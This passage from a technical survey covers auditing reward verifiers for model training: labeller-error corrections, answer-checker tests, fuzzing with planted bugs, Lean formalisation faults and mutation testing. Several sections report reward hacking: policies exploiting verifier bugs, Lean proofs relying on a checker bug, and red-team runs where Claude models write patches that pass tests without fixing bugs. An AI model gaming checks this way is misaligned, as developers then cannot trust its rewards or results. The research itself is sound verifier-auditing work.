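An audit of 25 complete groups therefore produces 200 labels but is only about as informative as 42 independent ones. Its confidence intervals should be about 2.2 times as wide as those from 200 independent labels, and if it finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 7% instead of 1.5%. Auditing one rollout from each of 200 problems avoids this loss of precision, although the labeller has to understand 200 problems instead of 25. If a sample includes several rollouts per problem, the developer can get a valid interval by bootstrapping whole problems instead of single rollouts.

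Clustering varied with the type of answer. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A partial run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave an overall correlation of 0.66, but that model was also compressed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Xin cautions that the correlation may partly reflect differences in difficulty between problems. That matters for explaining why verifiers fail, but the correlation makes an audit less informative whatever its cause. A more serious limitation for auditors is that Xin calculated the errors from rule-based verdicts and reference answers, without human labels. Xin also measured the correlation across all outputs, and it could differ in a sample of only acceptances or only rejections. The figure of 1.7 therefore indicates how large the problem could be, but a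 developer should estimate the correlation again for each audit.

Clustering also matters for training. If verifier errors tend to occur together within a group, there is less reason to think GRPO is robust to them. Researchers sometimes argue that it is robust because it compares each rollout with its group average, and a single error has little effect on an average of eight rewards. Xin didn't train any models, so the size of the effect on learning is unknown.

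### Correcting for mistakes by the labeller

The second labeller can also be wrong. In another part of Xin's study, two people labelled the same 200 answers and agreed on every one. Xin considers this suspiciously good for a task with ambiguous cases, and notes that the annotators may have shared assumptions. Two model reviews disagreed more often in Rajan's audit of accepted patches from a coding agent's training data. There, 6.4% of patches counted as wrong if both reviews had to find an error, and 10.5% if one was enough.

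Even two versions of one method can disagree. On three of their benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also tried a reduced audit that examines a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. The reduced audit rejected 63.6% of the accepted attempts, compared with 43.2% for the full audit, and the full audit confirmed only about half of the reduced audit's rejections. They attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions.

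If the developer knows how often a labeller errs, the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, a formula from epidemiology, can adjust the results. Let *s* be the labeller's *sensitivity*, the share of wrong outputs it labels as wrong, and let *c* be its *specificity*, the share of correct outputs it labels as correct. If the true share of wrong outputs in a sample is π, the labeller will on average label a share *p* as wrong, where

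$$p = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose the labeller in the worked example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, so it labels 3% of correct rollouts as wrong. It labelled 5% of the accepted rollouts as wrong, so the corrected share is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 2.3%. The same correction reduces the share of rejected rollouts that were correct from 15% to 5.7%. Together, these changes reduce the FPR from 3.8% to 1.6% and the FNR from 19.1% to 8.1%, which means more than half of the apparent verifier error was labeller error. J rises from 0.77 to 0.90.

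The denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is the labeller's own J. Dividing by it widens the confidence interval, especially if the labeller is poor. The corrected share can be negative, which usually means the sample is too small or the assumed error rates are wrong.

The correction needs values of *s* and *c* that apply to the outputs in the audit. The labeller may be unusually likely to accept a wrong output that the verifier also accepted, so the developer should measure the labeller's accuracy separately on outputs the verifier accepted and outputs it rejected. The labeller's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the outputs. In an exploratory part of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, judged programs by reading them without running them. It would rate a correct program from a small model above a false positive from the same model about 89% of the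 time. For programs it had written itself, the figure was 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop suggests that a labeller's accuracy on a weak policy's outputs may not carry over to a stronger policy's. It doesn't show that models are lenient towards their own work, because a second large model found the same programs about equally hard to judge.

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the need to know *s* and *c* in advance. It combines cheap labels on a large set of outputs with expert labels on a small random subset. Let *f* be 1 if the cheap labeller calls an output wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be the expert's label in the same format. If the large set has *N* outputs and the subset has *n*, the estimated share of wrong outputs is

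$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the cheap labeller's estimate, and the second corrects its average mistake. Suppose a model labels all 4,000 accepted rollouts and calls 7% of them wrong. An expert checks 200 of them at random and finds ten wrong. The model missed one of those ten and labelled five correct rollouts wrong. The second term is (1 − 5)/200, or −2%, so the corrected estimate is 7% − 2% = 5%.

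The expert's 200 labels alone would have given the same estimate, but less precisely. Adding the model's labels reduces the standard error from about 1.5 to 1.2 percentage points, roughly what 320 expert labels would achieve on their own. If the cheap labeller is bad enough, the second term varies so much that the combined estimate is less precise than one from the expert labels alone. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a theoretical result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The method treats the expert as always right, so it can't correct mistakes in the standard of correctness.

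### Auditing a test suite before training

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, tests whether a developer can find out where a verifier fails before using it as a reward. The verifier was the original test suite of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. The stricter labeller was a set of about 105 extra tests per problem from a project called MBPP+.

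Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and ran the original and extra tests on them. A problem's *leakiness* was, among the programs that passed the original tests, the share that failed the extra ones. This is the problem's accepted-error share, with the extra tests as the standard. Zhang then trained the model with GRPO on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward, and calculated the same share among the programs rewarded during training.

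The two measurements ranked the problems in a similar order. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. For two other small models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 problems that the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

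The audit needed only 16 programs per problem, but so small a sample can miss failures. Programs sampled during training revealed failures on 74 problems that had seemed clean in the audit. These problems had a median of only 14 programs that passed the original tests, and 14 clean results are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%. Faulty extra tests could also account for some of the correlation. Both measurements use the same extra tests, so a faulty one would raise a problem's score before and during training.

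Faulty extra tests turned out to be common. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them in the main model's runs, using written rules based on evidence for each problem. Only 47.57% were truly wrong code. The rest failed for reasons such as these:

- **Wrong expected outputs.** One problem asks for the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution returns the wrong length for some inputs, so 48 of the 102 extra tests demand incorrect answers.
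- **Invalid inputs.** A problem about whole numbers includes three tests with decimal numbers, which make reasonable programs crash.
- **Unstated conventions.** In a problem about filtering names, the reference solution applies a condition that the instructions don't mention.
- **Time limits.** Some programs are correct but too slow for the largest inputs.

The review also shows how much an audit's result depends on its rules. An early version put the share at 68.84%, and revisions lowered it to 59.91% and then 47.57% as Zhang found more faulty tests. New rules could only excuse programs, so further revisions could lower the share again. The shares for the other two models were 45.4% and 62.8%, though the model at 62.8% received the least scrutiny.

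Even the final figure is uncertain, because the programs are clustered by problem. Zhang resampled whole problems and got a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%, which is as wide as we would expect from only about 66 independent programs. If all 2,821 programs were independent, the interval would run from about 45.7% to 49.4%.

### Did the false positives harm the trained model?

Zhang also ran a controlled comparison in which one version of each run used the original tests as the reward and the other used only the extra tests. Both versions used the same models, problems and five random seeds, and trained for 400 steps per seed. Zhang then tested the models on 292 new problems, scoring both versions with extra tests.

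For the main model, the version trained on the extra tests had a solve rate 0.20 percentage points higher than the version trained on the original tests. The 90% interval, −0.42 to 0.74, was within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance for a negligible difference. The average reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. The leaky original tests therefore made training look much more successful than it was, but they did not measurably reduce the model's ability.

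This result rules out a large loss, but it is less reassuring than the 0.20 makes it look. Training improved scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.74 points would be roughly a third of the average gain. The extra tests were also used to reward one version and to judge both, so their faults affect the comparison.

The effect may be small because training didn't make the false positives more common. Their share of rewarded programs did not trend upward over 400 steps. In 800-step runs with the two other models, Zhang again found no growth, although the test was too weak to rule it out for one model. The models were already producing most of the same wrong outputs before training. On the problem with the largest persistent group of false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from each other, so the policy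 hadn't converged on one reusable trick.

Moya and colleagues saw the opposite in their digit task, where correctness collapsed because the policy could copy a hint and earn the reward every time. In Zhang's experiment, correct programs and false positives earned the same reward, and no simple shortcut worked across problems. Together, the two results suggest that the number of false positives matters less than whether the policy can easily learn to produce more of them.

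Zhang's comparison covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and brief training. A larger model might discover shortcuts that these models never produced. Even at this scale, the average may hide losses on particular kinds of problem. On 47 new problems where the original tests were leaky, the main model scored 1.60 points higher when trained on the extra tests, but one of the other models scored 1.39 points lower. Zhang treats these differences as exploratory.

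The audit was more clearly useful for deciding which tests to repair. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives. For some of those problems, the faulty tests were the extra ones.

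## Testing answer checkers on inputs with known verdicts

Unlike relabelling, testing an answer checker on constructed outputs doesn't require a second grader, because the correct verdicts are known in advance. If the reference is 1/2, for example, the checker should accept 0.5 and reject 1/3.

### Properties a checker should have

Tests of this kind are a form of *property-based testing*, in which a tester states a rule that should hold for every input and a program generates many inputs to find one that breaks it. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes an early tool for this. One example in the paper is the rule that reversing a list twice must return the original list. The tool can test this rule on any list without anyone having to work out the expected output.

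A related technique derives new tests from one that has already passed. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a report first circulated in 1998, proposed it for cases with no independent source of right answers. For an answer checker, the first test compares the reference answer with itself, and each rewrite of the answer is a new test.

The following properties suit most answer checkers:

- The checker accepts the reference as an answer to its own problem.
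- It accepts any rewrite that keeps the meaning, such as a different notation for the same number.
- It rejects any answer whose meaning has changed, including near misses.
- It rejects empty answers, refusals and placeholders.
- It returns a verdict. The tester counts a crash or a timeout separately, and never as a correct rejection.

Tests should include empty answers, even though they can look trivial. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a model compared answers with references on 273 constructed cases and made only three mistakes, all among the 60 cases with empty answers. Tests should also include wrong answers at varying distances from the correct one. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used solutions edited to lead consistently to a wrong number. One judge model accepted 71% of the solutions whose number was within 1% of the correct one, but only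 26% of those whose number was more than double it.

These tests can mislead if a rewritten answer doesn't have the verdict the tester assigned to it. Changing the sign of an answer usually makes it wrong, but not if the answer is 0. Whether two forms are equivalent can also depend on the question. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may both be acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. A careful tester leaves such pairs out or reports them separately.

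### One fraction, nine tests

Suppose the reference is one half, stored as `\frac{1}{2}` in LaTeX, the notation in which most mathematical datasets write their answers. A short program can produce these tests:

| Output | Change | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | none | accept |
| `\dfrac{1}{2}` | command for a larger fraction | accept |
| `\frac{1}{2}.` | full stop added | accept |
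| `\frac{2}{4}` | not reduced | accept, unless the question asks for lowest terms |
| `0.5` | decimal | accept, unless the question asks for a fraction |
| `\frac{1}{3}` | denominator raised by 1 | reject |
| `-\frac{1}{2}` | sign changed | reject |
| `\frac{2}{1}` | fraction inverted | reject |
| (nothing) | answer deleted | reject |

Widely used software fails some of these tests. *Where the Verifier Fails* reports that both tested configurations of math-verify, an open-source library for checking mathematical answers, rejected the version with the full stop and the fraction followed by a line break. One configuration also rejected `\dfrac{1}{2}`.

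### An audit of four checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails*, by the same Xin who measured how errors cluster within groups, applies this method on a large scale. The audit started from 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic because sets and intervals are rare in the existing datasets. It used 43 transformations in 14 categories and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers:

- math-verify with its default LaTeX extraction
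- math-verify restricted to plain expressions
- a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of models, which tidies both answers and compares the text
- a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra

Some checkers aren't built to handle every kind of rewrite. A string normaliser, for instance, may rely on another program to remove the box around an answer. Xin therefore assigned each checker a *contract*, a list of the categories it should handle, and scored it only on those. The first three columns of figures below come from the audit. The last column is calculated from the audit's counts and includes every equivalent rewrite that at least one checker had to handle.

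| Checker | Equivalent rewrites in contract | Accepted | Received a verdict | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| math-verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

The paper describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but the contracts exempt some checkers from difficult categories. The string normaliser rejected all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 sets, and none of these rejections count against it. Without the exemptions, its lead over the cascade disappears. Removing the synthetic answers also puts the cascade slightly ahead, at 88.3% to 87.8%. A contract is a fair way to decide whether software has a bug, but the last column is more useful for choosing a reward, because the policy loses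 the reward even when the contract allows the rejection.

The two configurations of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so the library's name alone doesn't identify the verifier. The differences were larger still for inputs whose acceptance Xin treated as a matter of specification. The default configuration accepted 75.1% of correct answers inside a box, the plain one accepted 8.0%, and the string normaliser accepted none.

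Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in math-verify's default configuration and 74.1% in its plain configuration. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult LaTeX, which would make it easy to fix. The rejection rates support that diagnosis, since the default configuration rejected 37.2% of the rewrites that changed only whitespace or punctuation and about 3% of all the others.

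But the 93.0% also reflects the choice of transformations, since about half of the scored rewrites were of this kind. The same configuration rejected rewritten sets at almost the same rate, 37.5%, but they made up only 3.8% of its failures because so few were scored. In a dataset full of set-valued answers, fixing how the checker handles sets would be more urgent.

### Crashes and rejections

The cascade accepted every equivalent rewrite on which it returned a verdict. On the other 12.7%, it crashed, timed out or could not parse the input. Xin uses the term *coverage* for the share of inputs on which a checker returns a verdict.

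If the training software turns a crash into a reward of 0, the crash has the same effect on the policy as a rejection, so a correct output that triggers one is a false negative. Distinguishing crashes from wrongful rejections still helps with repair, because parsing failures require a better parser and wrongful rejections require a better comparison. The distinction matters even more when measuring false positives, because a checker that crashes on every input never accepts a wrong answer and would appear to have an FPR of 0%.

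Error rates can also be misleading if they leave out inputs that received no verdict. In Xin's study of clustering, a checker that compared plain numbers returned "inapplicable" for percentages, intervals and sets. Error rates based only on its verdicts would have omitted those answers without warning.

### A tolerance that grows with the answer

To test for false positives, Xin added or subtracted 1 from numerical answers. Three of the checkers rejected all of these wrong answers. The cascade accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 on which it returned a verdict, and the reason is its rule for comparing an output *x* with a reference *x*\*:

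$$\frac{|x - x^*|}{|x^*|} \le 10^{-4}$$

For an answer that is off by one, the numerator is 1, so the rule accepts the answer whenever the reference is at least 10,000. The cascade rejected all 1,081 wrong answers whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was at or above it. The 16.0% is therefore the share of references in the sample that were at least 10,000, and a different dataset could produce almost any figure.

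A tolerance like this makes sense for measurements and rounded decimals, but not for a question that asks how many arrangements are possible. Requiring exact equality between whole numbers would stop the checker from accepting wrong counts. The false positive is systematic, but the policy can exploit it only on problems with large answers, and only by giving an answer very close to the correct one. Egashira and colleagues use much looser tolerances of 10% and 100% to create false positives in their training experiments.

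### Keeping the tests after a repair

Loosening a rule to fix one false negative can create false positives elsewhere. For example, a checker changed to treat 3.14 as π may start accepting rounded answers to problems that require exact ones. The failed test and its near misses are therefore worth keeping and rerunning after every change.

Zhao and colleagues built a system that automatically groups the errors a verifier makes on 5,000 labelled examples and proposes a rule for each recurring pattern. A rule becomes code only if it gives the right verdict on the examples that prompted it, causes no errors on similar-looking counterexamples, and adds no new errors across the whole pool of examples. A rule can also return no verdict, in which case a language model judges the answer.

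On four benchmarks of labelled answers, the system averaged 93.05% accuracy, compared with 65.80% for math-verify. Most of that gap comes from the language model, which scored 91.29% without the coded rules. The rules added 1.76 points and cut calls to the model by about a third.

### Fuzzing verifiers with planted bugs

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many unusual or malformed inputs to see where it fails. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic answers, short Python programs and tool calls. A tool call is a structured record that a language model writes to operate other software, such as one that names a calendar function and gives it a date and a time.

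Ray wrote a strict version and a deliberately buggy version of each verifier, with bugs modelled on mistakes programmers make in practice. The buggy maths verifier looked for the right number anywhere in the output, and it accepted 83.2% of wrong outputs. The buggy tool-call verifier checked only that the required fields were present, and it accepted 86.9%. The buggy code verifier allowed programs that printed the expected text without computing it, and it accepted 55.7%. The strict versions accepted no wrong outputs.

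These percentages can't tell us how common such bugs are or how much damage they do, because Ray chose both the bugs and the inputs that trigger them. The more useful experiment adds the strict checks one at a time. For tool calls, the FPR fell as follows:

| Check added | Wrong tool calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields only | 87.4% |
| Name of the tool | 74.8% |
| Values of the arguments | 37.4% |
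| No extra fields | 24.8% |
| No duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| Nothing outside the record | 0% |

Each check stopped a kind of mistake that earlier checks missed. The size of each step is less informative because there were eight kinds of mistake and nearly every step is a multiple of 12.5 points, as we would expect if each kind supplied an eighth of the test cases. Checking the argument values seems to matter most because it stopped three of the eight kinds.

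Ray also ran some of the same inputs through existing software that had no planted bugs. math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong maths outputs. Ray's strict standard required the reference value to be marked as the final answer, but in all ten it only appeared in the prose. Ray describes this as a difference in what the two verifiers are meant to accept, so it is weaker evidence of a bug than the off-by-one results.

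A verifier based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong answers, but its coverage was 76%, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it failed to parse any of them, so its result would look perfect without the coverage figure.

In a last set of experiments, simple search and learning algorithms chose outputs from a fixed pool of templates, using the buggy verifiers as the reward. On the maths tasks, one algorithm reached an average reward of 0.97, while the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its outputs. This confirms that reward alone can steer a search towards a planted bug. However, the experiments didn't use a language model, and the pool already contained the outputs that exploit the bugs, which a real policy would first have to produce.

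### When a valid proof establishes the wrong statement

Proof checkers can also misjudge whether a policy solved the original problem. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof and is very unlikely to make an error. But it checks the proof against a *formal statement*, a translation of the original problem into Lean's language. If the translation is wrong, a policy can earn the reward without solving the original problem, or fail because the translated problem is impossible to solve.

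*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examined five collections of Lean problems and found both kinds of fault. One olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. A widely used translation leaves out the second part, so a proof can pass without it. Another problem asks for a proof that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 midpoints between them. An early translation didn't say that the points were distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the translated statement was false and could not be proved.

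Lean's conventions also cause faults that are harder to notice, because a translation can look right to a mathematician and still mean something else. For example, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

Testing the statement itself can reveal some of these faults. A theorem should have no counterexample, and its assumptions should not contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions, and risky operations, such as division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. The programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five collections.

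That number counts findings, not faulty problems. Many findings are only warnings, one problem can trigger several, and the 13 versions overlap. For 398 findings, the programs also produced a proof or other mechanical evidence of the fault. Half of these, 199, came from one collection and concerned statements that could be declared as *axioms*, which a prover may cite without proving.

The programs can't determine whether a consistent, true statement matches the intended problem. That requires comparing the two, which language models can't yet do reliably. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of the problems it flagged were real mismatches. Its flags may still be good enough for choosing which problems a person should read first.

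The faults lowered measured ability in some cases and raised it in others. Two models had solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove. After the researchers corrected those statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates of the models tested. During training, an impossible statement wastes computing power, while one that is too weak can reinforce proofs of the wrong thing.

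The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let a proof appear to succeed without the kernel checking it, and at least three published proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. It turned up in a trained model's outputs, unlike Ray's planted bugs.

### From constructed tests to the policy's outputs

A checker's failures on constructed tests matter more when the policy often writes the kinds of answers that cause them. Software engineers call a description of how people will actually use a system its *operational profile*, and *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) uses these profiles to guide testing. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) points out that reliability measured under one profile has to be rescaled before it applies to another.

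For an answer checker, the rescaling is a weighted average. Let *r*ₖ be the checker's rejection rate for correct answers of form *k*, taken from constructed tests, and let *w*ₖ be the share of the policy's correct answers that have this form. Then

$$\mathrm{FNR} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here are two imaginary policies, with the rejection rates Xin measured for math-verify's default configuration. The example assumes the checker always accepts answers written like the reference.

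| Form of the correct answer | Rejected | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written like the reference | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| Extra whitespace or punctuation | 37.2% | 5% | 60% |
| Different delimiters | 18.7% | 4% | 4% |
| Rewritten set | 37.5% | 1% | 1% |
| **FNR** | | **3.0%** | **23.4%** |

The audit's rejection rate was 20.1%, while the same checker has an FNR of 3.0% with Policy A and 23.4% with the other policy. Policy A's result shows that the rate from constructed tests need not be a lower bound on the FNR for real outputs. Xin suggests that it is one, since real outputs also vary in ways that the tests leave out. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers had an average FNR between 7% and 14% on real maths outputs. Those figures come from a different mix of checkers, but they also suggest that constructed tests can overstate the FNR on real outputs.

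Neither Xin nor Ray estimates such weights. A developer could estimate them by sorting a sample of the policy's correct answers by form. The sample has to include correct answers that the checker rejected, or it will miss the most troublesome forms. Finding those answers still takes some relabelling. The categories should also be narrow. Math-verify may reject every answer with a final full stop and accept every answer with a leading space, and an average of the two error rates would be wrong for a policy that writes only one of these forms. Some answers will fit no tested category, and their share shows how much of the FNR remains unmeasured.

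The weights also change during training, yet Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs.

The same formula gives the FPR if the weights describe the policy's wrong answers. A low weight is less reassuring in this case, because training may increase it. A developer who finds a false positive in a constructed test therefore has reason to fix it before training starts, even if no sampled output contains it.

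## Testing test suites with wrong programs

A developer can test a test suite in much the same way as an answer checker, by running it on programs known to be wrong and counting how many it accepts. Choosing the programs is the hard part, because a program can be wrong in endless ways and a policy will make only some of those errors.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* makes wrong programs from a correct one. A tool makes one small change to a copy of the correct program, following a fixed rule called a *mutation operator*. Typical operators replace + with −, < with <=, "and" with "or", or one constant with another. Each altered copy is a *mutant*. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and a mutant that passes every test *survives*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

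Suppose a problem asks for a function that returns whether a person is at least 18. The correct program returns `age >= 18`, and the suite has two tests, which expect "false" for an age of 10 and "true" for 30. The table shows how six mutants do on those tests and on two more that could be added.

| Mutant | Test at 10 | Test at 30 | Test at 18 | Test at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age <= 18` | fails | fails | passes | fails |
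| `age == 18` | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| `age > 18` | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| `age >= 19` | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| `age >= 17` | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| `age > 17` | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The two original tests kill two of the six mutants, a mutation score of 33%. The mutant `age > 18` survives them because it is wrong only for people who are exactly 18. A test at 18 kills it and raises the score to 67%, and a test at 17 raises it to 83%. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, would not have revealed the gap, because the function has only one line and any test gives 100%.

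### Mutants that behave like the original

None of the tests kills `age > 17`, because for whole numbers it means the same as `age >= 18`. This is an *equivalent mutant*, and a suite should accept it. If the problem allows fractional ages, the same mutant is wrong for someone aged 17.5. If it allows only whole numbers, a developer who insists on killing every mutant may add a test that rejects correct programs.

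Two of the other mutants, `age > 18` and `age >= 19`, behave the same for whole numbers, so the score counts one mistake twice. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) treats a mutant as useful only if it compiles and is neither a duplicate nor equivalent to the original.

No method can find every equivalent mutant, because deciding whether two programs always behave alike is impossible in general. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthens the tests of a software benchmark, uses a language model to look for equivalent mutants among the survivors. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) analyzes 129 cases in which a model gave the wrong verdict on Java and C programs. In 37 of them, the model misjudged a detail of the programming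 language, such as how the ++ operator changes a variable in the middle of an expression.

Another approach is to change the specification first. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, alters part of a written proposal and has a language model edit the reference solution to match, so each mutant breaks a known requirement of the original proposal. After model and expert review, 1,688 mutants remained, and the original tests rejected only 1,031 of them (61%).

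### Using mutants to train a test writer

*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses mechanical mutants to train a language model that writes tests. The model writes one test at a time and gets a reward only if the test kills a mutant that its earlier tests missed. Redundant tests incur a penalty that grows as the suite gets longer.

The penalty exists because models tend to write redundant tests. When an earlier model, CodeRM-8B, wrote 20 tests per problem, a quarter of the tests accounted for more than 85% of the suite's mutation score.

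On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, the newly trained model killed 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests, while CodeRM-8B killed 45.5% with an average of 7.6. One problem is to decide whether rotating a list can sort it, and one mutant never tries rotating the list by one place. CodeRM-8B's tests used lists for which the correct answer didn't depend on that rotation. The new model killed the mutant by testing the list [2, 1], which can be sorted only by that rotation.

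The large gain in mutation score brought only a small gain in choosing correct programs. Zhu and colleagues used each model's tests to pick one of ten candidate programs for every problem. They picked a correct program for 48.8% of problems with the new model's tests and 45.7% with CodeRM-8B's, a difference of five problems. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, killed more mutants than CodeRM-8B (58.7%), but using its tests led to a correct pick for slightly fewer problems (44.5%). A higher mutation score therefore doesn't guarantee that a suite is better at judging the programs a model writes.

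Scores also vary with the problems. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) applied the same training method to a different base model. The trained model's test suites killed 74.5% of mutants on HumanEval+, but only 31.3% on functions from real software libraries. On contest problems, where the wrong programs were submissions by people, its suites rejected 32.4% of them. Because both the problems and the wrong programs differ, we can't tell from these figures whether human mistakes are harder to catch than mutants.

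### Past wrong submissions

Programming contests produce large archives of wrong programs. On the contest site Codeforces, participants can "hack" a rival's program by finding an input that makes it fail. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language model agent. The agent targets human submissions that pass the tests in a public dataset but fail the contest's official tests.

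The agent studies a submission, runs small experiments on it and writes an input meant to make it fail. A trusted solution supplies the expected output, so the agent can't introduce a wrong one. An attack succeeds only if the input is within the problem's limits, the trusted solution passes and the submission fails.

Before attacking, the agent also looks for faults in the programs that check inputs and outputs. One input checker rejected the smallest memory block that its problem allowed. Another accepted about 2 million pairs of friends in a problem with a limit of 100,000, which could make a correct program run out of time. Human experts had to write or fix the checking programs in fewer than 5% of cases.

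The best attacker, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.8% of the submissions, or 23.8% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Shi and colleagues then added the successful inputs to the dataset's tests. Their results on 2,000 problems, converted to error rates, are as follows:

| Type of problem | FPR before | FPR after | FNR before | FNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard judging | 14.3% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
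| Special checker | 16.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.6% |

The fall in the FPR probably overstates the benefit for new programs, because the agent designed its inputs to expose wrong submissions from the same dataset. The paper attributes the slight rise in the FNR to hidden bugs in programs that the dataset labels as correct. That is possible, but some of these programs may be correct, and finding out would require relabelling them.

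The new tests also lowered language models' pass rates by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. If all the verdicts are right, the tests caught an extra 5% to 9% of the models' wrong programs, compared with an extra 11% to 12% of wrong human submissions. The two measurements may cover different problems, but they suggest that tests aimed at people's mistakes also catch some of models' mistakes.

A small experiment trained Qwen3-4B with either the old tests or the new ones, then tested it on 287 problems from a different contest site. The reported percentages correspond to 122 problems solved on the first attempt before training, 126 after training with the old tests and 134 after training with the new ones. The paper gives one result for each version, and the eight-problem difference between the two trained versions could be due to chance.

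### Programs written to pass the tests

A model can also look at the tests and write a wrong program that passes them. Kiele and colleagues measured how much seeing the tests helps. They gave five language models a correct program and asked them to add a subtle bug that the problem's own tests would miss. They then ran a much larger suite to confirm the bug. The table shows the share of mutants that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite.

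| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Language models that didn't | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a mechanical tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The mechanical tool is more useful than one would think from its percentages, because it makes many mutants with very little compute. The models that saw the tests were better at putting bugs in places that the original tests didn't check, but their bugs weren't subtler, since mutants from all three sources failed a similar share of the larger suite. Some of the confirmed bugs may not be real, because Zhang found wrong expected outputs and invalid inputs in the larger suite for MBPP.

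Rajan tried a similar attack on SWE-bench Verified, where each task comes from a bug report in a real software project and has a *reference patch*, the developers' own fix. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote up to three patches for each of 49 tasks, trying to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan gave it the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, labelled as the fix to avoid.

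The attacker passed the tests on 14 tasks, but a passing patch isn't necessarily wrong. Rajan therefore compared every passing patch with the reference patch, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model. On three of the tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference or trivially different from it. On the other 11 (22.4% of all tasks), the tests accepted a patch with different behavior. Without the comparison, the figure would have been 28.6%.

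Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ran it three times with the excerpt from the reference patch and three times without it.

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that differs on any tested input | Tasks where it differs on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, no excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

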